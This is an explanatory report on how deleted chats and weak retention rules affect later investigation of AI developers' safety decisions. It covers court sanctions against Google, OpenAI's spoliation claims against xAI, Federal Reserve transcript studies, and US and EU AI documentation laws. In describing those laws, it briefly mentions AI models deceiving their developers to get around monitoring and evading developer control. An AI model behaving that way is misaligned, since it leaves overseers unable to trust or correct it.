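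Different numbers would give different answers, and the example leaves out criminal charges, bad publicity and higher settlements. The main difficulty, whatever the numbers, is that both columns depend on what the chats contained. Google deleted the chats that could show whether it benefited from deletion. The surviving chats can't replace them as evidence, because they are probably the less sensitive ones.

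Another weakness of the calculation for AI safety is that it assumes a lawsuit. If an AI developer overrules an engineer and nobody outside the company learns of it, there is no case in which a judge could penalize the deletion of her messages, and the company often has no duty to keep them.

Even a successful penalty would not recover a deleted message. In the earlier example, the company's server might delete the engineer's warning about the safety filter a day after the lawyer's letter, on March 11. Jurors could presume that the message was unfavorable, and the injured client could win. But nobody would learn from the verdict exactly what the engineer had reported, whether her manager read it or who decided to keep selling the product.

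### Did companies change what they do?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who was among those suing Google, hoped the 2023 ruling would influence other companies. In *Attorney General Bonta Secures Court Order Sanctioning Google for Destroying Evidence* (2023), he described the sanction as a "strong" message.

Google stopped deleting the chats of employees under a legal hold in February 2023, a few weeks after Donato's hearing and before he ruled. The most likely reason seems to be the prospect of a penalty, as the Justice Department was about to file its own motion. But by then more than two years had passed since Epic sued, and most of the relevant chats were gone.

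It is much harder to measure whether other companies followed. A company that quietly lengthened its retention period would have little reason to announce it, and one that moved sensitive discussions to phone calls would leave no evidence to count. Court disputes mostly reveal companies that were not deterred, so treating them as a sample of all companies would understate how well penalties deter deletion.

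### Cases with harsher outcomes

Some courts have ended a case over deleted messages. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2020), the self-driving car company WeRide accused former executives and a rival firm of taking its trade secrets. The rival's chief executive had introduced an app for disappearing messages and told staff they had "better" use it, according to a brief that OpenAI (2026) filed in its own dispute over deleted messages. The federal court in Northern California had a neutral inspector investigate the destruction of evidence. It then issued "terminating sanctions," which meant WeRide won without having to prove its claims at trial.

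The defendants in *WeRide* had gone further than Google. They moved to the app after a judge had specifically ordered them not to destroy evidence, and their email system kept deleting messages. Google, by contrast, breached a general duty to preserve evidence. It also kept a huge number of other documents, so Donato could hold a meaningful trial without the chats. A default judgment against Google would also have changed how millions of people get their apps, even though no jury had decided whether Google had broken antitrust law.

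Texas courts have been severe too. OpenAI cites *Calsep v. Dabral* (2023), in which the federal appeals court that covers Texas upheld a judgment and damages against a party that had destroyed electronic evidence. The party's repeated violations helped justify the result. In a 2020 case, a Texas judge recommended a default judgment after a party destroyed evidence several times.

A party that deletes messages can also go unpunished when it loses the case. In *Herzig v. Arkansas Foundation for Medical Care* (2019), two men who were suing their former employer had moved their conversations to Signal. The judge called this "intentional, bad-faith spoliation of evidence" (as quoted by OpenAI) and said it warranted a sanction, but he never chose one because he dismissed their claims on the merits. Like Mehta, he did not need a penalty to decide the case, although in *Herzig* it was the plaintiffs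 who had deleted messages.

### OpenAI's accusation against xAI

A dispute between two AI developers may show whether courts will be stricter. Elon Musk's social media company, X Corp., and his AI company, xAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025. They claim that Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out competing chatbots such as xAI's Grok. On February 2, 2026, OpenAI accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026).

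The accusation rests mainly on a sworn statement by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 25, 2025. He says that disappearing messages were "the default way to communicate within the company" and that its senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal. As soon as the CFO joined, John Hering, an investor in xAI and a friend of Musk's, told him to use Signal. The former CFO says Musk later began directing employees to XChat, X's own messaging service, which can also delete messages automatically.

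According to the statement, the former finance chief communicated with Musk about business only on these two apps, and Musk set their messages to disappear within a week. They discussed xAI's strategy and finances and how Grok compared with its competitors. Executives chose shorter timers for more sensitive information. He says staff used email much less than at any other company he had worked for in his 25-year career. He also doesn't recall anyone at xAI telling him to preserve documents, although xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in another case.

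If Musk used a one-week timer throughout that summer, messages read before August 18 would have disappeared by the day his companies filed this lawsuit, including the discussions in which they decided to sue.

His statement is detailed and was made under oath, but he now works for OpenAI and was at xAI for less than four months. He has direct knowledge of his own messages with Musk, but he is inferring Musk's motive when he says Musk wanted "to ensure that communications were not preserved." That motive would be enough for Rule 37(e)'s severe remedies only if Musk wanted to keep the messages from an opponent in this litigation, rather than from hackers, journalists or rival companies. The short timers for sensitive information fit either explanation. If there was in fact no preservation notice, that is better evidence for OpenAI, because a company that only feared leaks could still have told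 its executives to save what a court might need.

OpenAI must also show when xAI's duty to preserve messages began. It suggests June 10, 2024, when Apple announced the deal and Musk threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies. Musk reacted angrily but didn't clearly threaten to sue. Still, a plaintiff chooses when to sue and usually prepares for some time, so OpenAI has a good argument that xAI expected this lawsuit well before August 2025. The other case against OpenAI may have required xAI to keep some of the same messages, such as comparisons between Grok and ChatGPT, though a duty in one lawsuit doesn't automatically create the same duty in another.

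Musk's earlier disputes help OpenAI show that he knew the risk. In October 2022, when Twitter was suing to make him complete his purchase of the company, a Delaware judge concluded that he and others had probably let relevant Signal messages disappear. He bought Twitter later that month, so the case never reached trial. In September 2025, the judge in *Musk v. Altman* wrote that something had "likely gone significantly wrong" with the text messages Musk had handed over. If OpenAI's allegations about 2025 are true, neither the Delaware finding nor Google's experience in California changed his habits.

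### What OpenAI wants from the court

OpenAI asked the court to order xAI and its executives to stop using disappearing messages for business and to certify that they had done so. They could keep using Signal with the timer off. OpenAI cited a March 2025 ruling about US government officials' Signal messages, in which a judge in Washington required the officials to preserve the messages and report how they were doing so. The order against xAI would help a later investigator more than anything else OpenAI requested, because it would save messages that nobody had yet deleted.

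OpenAI also wanted a neutral expert to find out how much xAI had lost and whether anyone could recover it, as in *WeRide*, and a court-appointed official to settle disputes about the inspection. Under this proposal, the judge would consider an adverse inference or dismissal only after the inspection. To justify a penalty, OpenAI's lawyers relied partly on a court's inherent power to punish abuse and on a 2011 Texas ruling that sanctions should deter spoliation. That argument may be weaker now, because the committee that drafted the 2015 version of Rule 37(e) wrote that it bars courts from using inherent authority to decide when certain measures apply to lost electronic information.

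### xAI's answer

Before filing the motion, OpenAI had formally asked X and xAI to admit or deny that Musk and other staff had used disappearing messages to discuss matters relevant to the lawsuit. According to OpenAI, the two companies refused to answer on December 8, 2025, calling the question irrelevant. On December 31, they said they were not currently aware of any such messages and denied the request on that basis. OpenAI objected that nobody could be aware of messages that had disappeared, and asked the court to treat the answer as an admission.

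OpenAI is right that the denial doesn't address the question asked. xAI could have asked Musk whether he had used Signal for business, and he could have answered even if no messages survived. Under the federal rules, a party that claims not to know must say that it has made a reasonable inquiry, and OpenAI says xAI described none.

In April 2026, X's lawyers also complained to the court that OpenAI had "persistently evaded" its own discovery obligations, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether xAI deleted relevant messages.

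### Where the case stands

No ruling on OpenAI's February motion appears to be public as of late November 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' May *Order* (2026) addressed three motions the parties filed in April, including OpenAI's request for more documents from X and xAI. In a separate dispute, Judge Mark Pittman refused to exclude Musk's Tesla and SpaceX emails from discovery, according to MacTech's *Judge nixes Elon Musk’s attempt to keep his emails out of discovery* (2026).

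Those emails could replace some of what disappeared. If Musk discussed Apple's deal from his Tesla account, OpenAI may still get his views in writing. Rule 37(e) doesn't allow sanctions for losing information that other discovery can replace. But the emails probably can't replace Musk's conversations with the former finance chief, who says they never discussed business by email.

Apple left the case in September 2026. Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, reported that the claims against OpenAI would continue. By then, xAI was part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (Infobae, 2026) reports that on November 17 Pittman set a jury trial for March 15, 2027, and told the parties to expect it to last no more than three or four days. That would leave little time for testimony about who used Signal and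 why, on top of the antitrust claims.

OpenAI has also asked Pittman to rule in its favor without a trial, arguing that its deal with Apple was never exclusive. Musk's companies replied on October 21 that a jury should decide this (Koenig, 2026, *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*). If Pittman grants OpenAI's request, he may see no need to decide what happened to xAI's messages, just as the judge in *Herzig* never chose a penalty. If the case goes to trial and the deletion is still in dispute, he will have to decide before the verdict what jurors may infer from it.

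## Does a permanent record make people less frank?

Enforcers and some judges want companies to keep more of what their staff write. Defenders of unrecorded talk reply that people voice doubts more freely when nothing is kept, so a company that saves every message may save only cautious ones. Unlike the privacy and security reasons for deletion, this objection is about the quality of the company's decisions. If an engineer says nothing about a failing safety filter because the chat is permanent, neither her manager nor a later investigator gets the warning.

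The claim is hard to test because unrecorded talk normally leaves nothing to compare with recorded talk. The US Federal Reserve accidentally created an exception.

### The transcripts that survived at the Fed

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. The Federal Reserve's seven governors and 12 regional bank presidents all join the discussion, but only 12 of them vote at any one meeting. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) reports that members believed staff erased the tapes afterward. Staff did record over them, but first typed up a nearly verbatim transcript, which they kept.

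Most members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay and soon extended the policy to future meetings. Chairman Alan Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements."

Before the discovery, members were in much the same position as Google's employees under the old chat default. They were recorded, but they expected the recording to disappear, leaving only a short published account that did not name the speakers. Afterward, they knew that outsiders would eventually read almost everything they said, with their names attached. Because the change surprised most members and was unrelated to how well their discussions were going, economists treat it as a natural experiment, an event that resembles an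 experiment although no researcher arranged it.

### Did members stop disagreeing with the chairman?

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) asked whether publication made members less willing to disagree. They used transcripts from 1989 to 1997, when Greenspan would propose an interest rate, hear everyone's view and then call a vote. The transcripts showed whether each member had spoken against the proposal at each meeting.

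Most of the disagreement did not show up in the votes. Meade (2005), who collected the data, found that members officially dissented 7.5 percent of the time but disagreed over interest rates in discussion roughly 30 percent of the time. She also cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, which found that justices dissented in 9 percent of official decisions but 40 percent of private conference votes. An AI developer's decision record could be just as misleading if it listed only who gave final approval for a release.

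After 1993, members were less likely to speak against Greenspan's proposal, even when Meade and Stasavage allowed for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Their explanation is that policymakers want to make the right decision but also to look competent, so they may keep a doubt to themselves if the public will later read it.

They also checked members' votes. The Fed had always published these, so publishing the transcripts should not have affected how members voted, and it did not. If members had simply come to agree more, dissenting votes should have fallen too. But official dissent was already so rare that it had little room to fall, so this check is less decisive than it looks.

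Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, were not persuaded. They argued that the drop in disagreement was small, that new members with moderate views had joined the committee, and that Greenspan may have been working harder to win agreement. They searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 for words and phrases people use when giving reasons, and found them in 14.3 percent of sentences before the change and 18.6 percent afterward.

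That increase began around the time Greenspan became chairman in 1987, and publication did not cause it. Publication had no significant effect on reasoning once Gardner and Woolley controlled for the chairman, economic conditions and other factors. Members changed how informally they spoke, but only briefly.

But their measure can't show whether members became less frank. A member who privately doubted Greenspan's proposal but gave a long, well-argued speech in its favor would score highly. Both results can be true, because members could have reasoned as much as before while disagreeing less often.

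*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) covers 347 meetings, compared with 72 in Meade and Stasavage's study. It counts a member as disagreeing if the interest rate she recommended was at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chair's. Before the change, governors disagreed 29 percent of the time. Afterward, disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and about 4 among regional presidents. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of publication from the effect of changes in the economy, but both groups faced the same economy, so economic changes can't easily explain why the governors changed more.

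### Better preparation and fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues looked for benefits as well as harms. They reasoned that people who expect an audience may prepare more carefully, which they call discipline, but may also avoid standing out, which they call conformity. Competent people tend to reach the right answer and therefore agree with one another, so an outsider may assume that a lone dissenter doesn't understand the subject.

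The format of the meetings helped separate the two effects. Members first presented their views of the economy, which they had spent weeks preparing, while Greenspan said little. Greenspan then opened the discussion of what to do. Discipline should show up mainly in the presentations, and conformity in the discussion, where members had to react to him.

Many things besides publication changed between the years before and after 1993, so Hansen and colleagues also compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers have more to prove, so publication should affect them more, whereas a recession affects everyone at the meeting. Suppose a newcomer and a veteran each asked two questions per meeting before the change, and afterward the newcomer averaged one and the veteran 1.8. The veteran's drop of 0.2 might be due to the economy, but researchers can more plausibly attribute the newcomer's extra drop of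 0.8 to publication.

The table shows how the 19 people who were members when the transcripts came to light changed in the policy discussion. The last column gives the extra change for a newcomer, compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average level before publication.

| What members did in the policy discussion | Average change | Extra change for a newcomer |
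|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | Up 30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | Down 16% | Down 34% |
| Questions asked | Down 29% | Down 52% |
| Numbers cited | Up 45% | Up 78% |

Members made longer speeches with more data, and interrupted and questioned one another less. Part of the average drop in statements may come from the Fed's light editing of the transcripts, which began after 1993 and could have removed short interjections. Editing is less likely to explain the difference between newcomers and veterans, unless the editors treated them differently.

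In the prepared part of the meeting, newcomers cited more numbers than before, relative to veterans, and covered a wider range of topics than their colleagues. Both results suggest discipline, but the evidence from numbers is weaker. Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false date, October 1990, when nothing had happened. Newcomers' use of numbers in the prepared part appeared to rise by about as much, although the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The result for topics did not have this problem.

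The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on questions. The researchers used software to sort the committee's language into 40 topics, then estimated how likely each speech was to contain no dissent, based on what open dissenters in Meade's data tended to talk about. This likelihood did not clearly change on average across all members, but it rose by 3.5 percent for newcomers relative to veterans. With 70 topics, the effect for newcomers was about the same size but no longer statistically significant. It was also not significant when the researchers used Meade and Stasavage's own record of who had disagreed.

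The studies also differ on who was most affected. Hansen and colleagues found that their main results became stronger when they excluded every governor except Greenspan, which suggests that regional presidents worried more about their reputations. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor cared more. The two teams measured different behavior over different periods, but a company should be careful about predicting which of its staff would go quiet.

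### Did the decisions get worse?

A committee can voice less disagreement and still decide well if its members bring better information. Hansen and colleagues tried to weigh the two effects by checking whether the topics a member raised turned up later in what colleagues said. Influence over members who were themselves influential counted for more. After publication, newcomers became more influential relative to veterans. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the following meeting rose by 1.6 to 12.4 percent, depending on how the researchers measured the similarity of two speeches. The researchers concluded that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

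That conclusion may be too generous. The measure detects shared topics, so a newcomer who guessed what Greenspan would want to discuss next, and raised it first, would also look influential. The measure does not show whether Greenspan changed his mind, or whether anyone was right.

Iaryczower and colleagues addressed the quality of decisions more directly with a mathematical model. In it, the economy is either in a boom, which calls for higher interest rates, or in a recession, which calls for lower ones. Each member has imperfect private information about which it is. She recommends a policy by weighing that information against her own leanings and how the recommendation will make her look. The researchers estimated these weights from 5,570 recommendations between 1970 and 2008. They then calculated how often members would have been right throughout the period if outsiders had seen every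 recommendation, and how often if outsiders had seen only the final decision.

Members made better recommendations under openness in recessions and under secrecy in booms. Openness was better overall for someone who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, mainly because members who habitually favored high or low rates held back that bias to look competent and impartial. If this explanation is right, some of the lost disagreement had little value.

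The result depends on the model, because nobody can observe the correct interest rate, and the researchers had to infer it from the same recommendations they were judging. Openness also had a drawback in the model. Once their words were public, regional presidents responded more to unemployment in their own districts, and larger differences between districts led to more mistakes. People on the record may try to impress an audience as well as avoid offending it, so an engineer who expects journalists to read her messages some day could exaggerate a risk as easily as hide it.

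### How far the Fed resembles an AI company

The Fed's staff had kept transcripts for years without any effect on the members who did not know about them. Members changed their behavior because they learned that outsiders would read their words. An AI developer that saves its internal chats does not publish them, and most will never leave the company without a lawsuit or an investigation. An engineer therefore has less reason than a Fed governor to worry that the public will read what they say.

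She has more reason to worry about her employer, which can search her messages the same day and dismiss her. Fed governors have terms of up to 14 years, and regional presidents have renewable five-year terms. Researchers who saw OpenAI fire three colleagues after looking at their phones may reasonably feel less secure than these officials. So the Fed results could overstate or understate the effect of a permanent record at an AI company, depending on whom its staff fear.

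Deleting records does little to make people frank when their boss is in the conversation. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, once said that a young, ambitious regional president with "a family to feed" tended to moderate his opposition to the governors. Hansen and colleagues take the remark from a book published in 1987, when members still thought staff erased the tapes, so that belief had evidently not made everyone frank.

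Company staff can also move a conversation elsewhere more easily than the Fed's members could. The Fed largely follows a federal open-meetings law, although it may meet in private. Hansen and colleagues say following this law kept the whole committee from meeting informally beforehand. Greenspan visited governors one by one in the week before a meeting, but those visits don't seem to explain the results, which held up when the governors were excluded. At Google, by contrast, a few employees set up a WhatsApp group the day they noticed they could no longer turn chat history off.

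Other Google employees seem to have kept talking on the record. The number of saved chats from at least two trial witnesses jumped once the deletion stopped. The increase can't show what they left out, but it is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that a permanent record drives all serious discussion out of chat.

The Fed studies don't measure the effect of fearing a lawsuit. A Fed governor might look foolish when a transcript came out, but nobody was likely to sue over it. At a company, a written estimate of how often a product fails may become the main evidence against the people who sold it. Google's lawyers cited this kind of risk in 2008 when they told staff to write less freely. If an AI developer's lawyers give engineers the same advice, it could keep more people from writing frankly than the retention setting does, and a shorter retention period would not undo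 that.

The drop in questions is probably the finding that applies best to AI safety, because its likely cause is the fear of looking ignorant to a later reader, which has little to do with interest rates. A new engineer who asks why the team dropped a test may expose a mistake that everyone else has stopped noticing. If she fears the question will look stupid in a permanent chat, she may not ask it.

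Suppose a company's engineers would mention 30 doubts about a model if nothing were kept, and a permanent record makes them withhold a third, roughly the drop among Fed governors. The company would hear 10 fewer doubts but have a record of the other 20.

| | Doubts the managers hear | Doubts an investigator can read later |
|---|---|---|
| Messages disappear | 30 | 0 |
| Messages last | 20 | 20 |

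The investigator is clearly better off when messages last. Whether the company makes better decisions depends on what the ten missing doubts were. If they were hunches that nobody could support, losing them may do little harm, and employees may back the other 20 with better evidence. But early warnings about a new technology often start as hunches, and one of the ten could have been the important one.

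### Keeping a record without recording everything

The Fed and the Bank of England both reduced the risk to frank discussion by delaying publication of their transcripts, the Fed by five years and the Bank of England by eight. Gardner and Woolley conclude that five years is enough to protect deliberation. But they had no shorter delay to compare it with, so they can't tell how much of the protection came from the delay.

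An AI developer could promise its staff that nobody outside the company would read their discussions for several years, but it could not guarantee this, because a court can order it to hand over relevant messages at any time. A long delay would also make the record less useful for preventing a second accident. Someone with a duty of confidentiality, such as a regulator or an outside evaluator, would need access much sooner than the public.

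At the Fed, publication seems to have improved what members prepared in advance but inhibited the discussion that followed. A developer could therefore require written assessments before a release meeting, let people argue aloud without a recording, and then have each of them write down a final view. The Bank of England's reforms also left part of its discussion off the record, since they provided for publishing only some transcripts.

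Suppose the engineer writes before the meeting that the safety filter is failing and the company should withdraw the product. Afterward, she writes that she accepts keeping it on sale with closer monitoring. An investigator would not know what was said in the meeting, but would see that she had changed her position within an hour and could ask her why. If the company kept only her final view, it would look as if she had never objected.

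The manager should also speak last. Greenspan opened the policy discussion with his own proposal, so anyone who disagreed had to contradict him by name. Collecting the assessments before anyone learns what the manager wants would remove some of that pressure, whether or not the company keeps a record.

An AI developer could test these arrangements by lengthening the retention period for some teams, chosen at random, a few months before others. An outside evaluator who does not pass on names could ask both groups whether they had recently kept a safety concern to themselves, and where they would have raised it. The developer could not simply count the objections and questions each group raised, because some of the chats would already have been deleted. The Fed could be studied only because its staff had secretly kept records that members thought no longer existed, and employees would be right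 to distrust a company that did the same to them.

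## Can documentation laws replace informal records?

If saved chats make engineers cautious and deleted ones leave investigators nothing to read, the law could instead require companies to record their safety decisions in formal documents. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all now have laws that make AI developers document some of their safety work. How useful these documents are to a later investigator depends on four separate duties: to create a document, to keep it, to hand it over, and to let someone independent audit it. A law can be strict about one duty and omit another, for instance by requiring a developer to publish a safety report but not to keep the test results behind it.

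The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on a "large frontier developer," a company that trains such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws mainly address catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incidents count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A dispute over whether a chatbot harms individual teenagers in separate incidents would fall outside these definitions.

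### California's SB 53

California's law took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described its successor as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from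 using its models internally.

The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The definition is narrow and covers theft or loss of control of a model only if someone is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. On the published facts, the breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

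The duty to keep documents is much weaker than the duty to create them. If a developer redacts part of a document it publishes, for example to protect a trade secret, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The Legislature did not specify when the five years begin, though the date of publication is the natural reading. The law sets no retention period for the full risk assessments or for the evidence behind an incident report. A developer that leaves a paragraph out of a summary, instead of redacting it, can therefore delete it.

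The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks, which are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 doesn't entitle the office to see the assessment behind a summary. The attorney general can still subpoena documents under his ordinary powers, as he did over the Hugging Face break-in, but a subpoena can't recover a document the company lawfully deleted beforehand.

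SB 53 does not require an audit. An earlier version would have required one every year from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had a much stronger retention rule. According to the National Law Review, a developer would have had to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol, with records and dates of every revision, while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. The bill also would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for the same period.

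That rule has been repealed. The governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that she signed separately on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the whole original article with one modeled on California's. The developer now has to keep only unredacted information, and only for five years.

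Suppose a developer publishes a redacted framework in January 2027 and withdraws the model it covers in December 2030. Under the original rule, the company would have had to keep the full text and its revision history until December 2035. Under the final rule, it can delete the redacted passages in January 2032, if the retention period runs from publication, and it need not keep a separate revision history.

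The final act is stricter than California's in other ways. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and an incident report is due within 72 hours. That period can start before the company confirms the incident, once it has learned enough to reasonably believe one occurred. As with the Medicare breach, establishing the start date could depend on employees' messages, which the act does not require the company to keep.

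New York's RAISE Act has no audit requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that negotiators also dropped the whistleblower protections that earlier drafts had included.

### Illinois and the annual audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Its framework, release summaries and quarterly reports resemble California's, and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents matches New York's. The main addition is an annual audit, starting January 1, 2028. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the audit requirement as a move from documents that developers write themselves to independent verification.

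The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with its duties, explain any material departures from them, and assess the developer's internal controls. Those duties include following the developer's own framework, so the auditor has to check whether the developer released its models as it had promised.

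The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But the act does not mention interviews with employees, and the developer may forbid the auditor to take notes, copy documents or remove them from its offices. The developer also doesn't have to preserve its internal messages until the auditor arrives. If the auditor found that a team had discussed a release in chats that no longer existed, the auditor could criticize the missing records as a weak control but couldn't read the chats.

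The audit report has the longest retention period in any of the state laws. The company must keep an unredacted copy "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years." A court could read "a frontier model" to mean any of the company's frontier models. Under that reading, a developer that always has one deployed could never delete an audit report.

Officials may never see the unredacted report. The company publishes a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report and sends that version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. No state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report (DLA Piper, 2026). Legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one anyway, because they exempted any unredacted report or auditor's notes in the state's possession from public records requests.

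### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Article 53 requires developers to keep up-to-date technical documentation of how they trained and tested a model, including the main design choices and the reasons for them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also describe their evaluations and adversarial testing, document serious incidents, and report those incidents without undue delay. The act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

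A developer established outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. This rule normally applies to American developers. The ten-year requirement covers only the documentation, not the discussions that went into it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a decision record. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. For each model with systemic risk, signatories give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and how they decided to go ahead. They also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. The code requires them to keep the model's safety documentation for at least ten years and records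 of serious incidents for at least five.

The European Commission, which runs the AI Office, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance, which could include chats that still exist. It can also test the model and appoint independent experts for its evaluations, though the act doesn't require an annual audit like the one in Illinois.

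The table compares what each law requires a developer to produce. None of the three states' penalty clauses expressly mentions a failure to keep a document. A state could argue that a redacted report does not comply with the law unless the company keeps the redacted passages, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

| Duty | Retention period | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: framework and release summaries | 5 years, for redacted information only | The public | $1 million per violation |
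| California: incident reports and internal-risk summaries | None set | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York: framework and release summaries | 5 years, for redacted information only | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| New York: incident reports and internal-risk summaries | None set | Office in the Department of Financial Services | As above |
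| Illinois: framework and release summaries | 5 years, for redacted information only | The public | $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois: incident reports and internal-risk summaries | None set | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general | As above |
| Illinois: annual audit report | Deployment plus 5 years | The public, the agency and the attorney general, all with redactions | As above, for failing to have the audit or to publish or send the report |
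| EU: technical documentation | 10 years, for the representative's copy | AI Office and national authorities, on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code: safety report and key decisions | At least 10 years | AI Office | None for the code itself, which is voluntary |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, while the EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million.

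### A dispute before a release, five years later

Suppose a large American developer plans to release a model in Europe and the United States on March 1, 2028. In the last test, the model's filter lets through 14 of 200 requests for help with biological weapons. An engineer writes in the project chat: "These requests are too easy. A real attacker would do better. We should wait two weeks and test again." The head of product replies that the release date can't change.

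The risk team then concludes in a 60-page assessment that the risk is acceptable, without mentioning the engineer. The company publishes a four-page summary, reporting that the filter blocked 93 percent of dangerous requests. It withdraws the model two years later, and in April 2033 an investigator asks how it made the decision.

The published summary probably still exists, because anyone could have saved a copy. If the company blacked out part of it, California, New York and Illinois required the company to keep that part only until March 1, 2033, so the company may have deleted it a month ago. None of the three states required the company to keep the 60-page assessment. The quarterly summaries may survive in government files, where the company can't delete them, but they concern risks from internal use and may not mention this test.

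The Illinois audit report for 2028 must still exist, since the company has to keep it until at least March 2035. Its value depends on what the auditor saw. If the company's framework promised a review of safeguards before each release, the risk team could show the auditor the 60-page assessment as proof that it had done one. The auditor could then honestly find that the company had complied, but someone who had read the chat might have asked whether the test was hard enough.

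The EU documentation should last until March 2038 and include the test and its results. If the company signed the code, the investigator should also find a record of the decision to proceed and an explanation of why the company considered the risk acceptable. This is far more than the American laws would preserve. But the company writes the explanation itself, and the code's duty to track key decisions does not clearly cover objections that managers dismissed.

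So none of these laws would have required anyone to keep the engineer's message. It would survive if the company's own retention schedule were long enough, if a litigation hold covered the chat, or if a regulator had asked for it in time. Its contents would also survive if she had copied them into the risk assessment and the company had kept the assessment.

The loss could also make the laws harder to enforce. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The 93 percent figure is accurate, but whether it was misleading depends partly on whether the people who published it knew that the test was too easy. The chat was the best evidence that they did.

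### What brokers, auditors and nuclear plants must keep

Older rules in other industries fill some of these gaps. Broker-dealers generally have to keep their business communications for three years. Under a rule like that, the company would have had to keep the engineer's message until March 2031, whether or not anyone thought it important, but the investigator would still have arrived two years too late. The rule also makes companies keep a lot of trivial and personal material, and it doesn't require anyone to explain a decision.

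Auditors of public companies have to record their reasoning. Congress tightened the rules in 2002, after staff at Arthur Andersen destroyed documents about their client Enron, and auditors must now keep their working papers for seven years. The papers must be clear enough for an experienced auditor who had no part in the work to understand what the team did, what evidence it found and what it concluded. They must also record any disagreements among team members about the final conclusions on significant matters, and how the team resolved them. Once the file is complete, the auditors may not delete anything from it, and they must date and explain anything they add.

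The Securities and Exchange Commission also requires auditors to keep messages they send or receive in connection with an audit if the messages contain opinions or analysis about it, even if they contradict the final conclusion. If AI developers had a similar rule, they would have to keep the engineer's message, because it gives an opinion about the test on which the company relied, but not a chat about a colleague's birthday. The Illinois law has no such rule and lets the developer stop its auditor from keeping notes, so in 2033 nobody might be able to check how the auditor reached a favorable conclusion.

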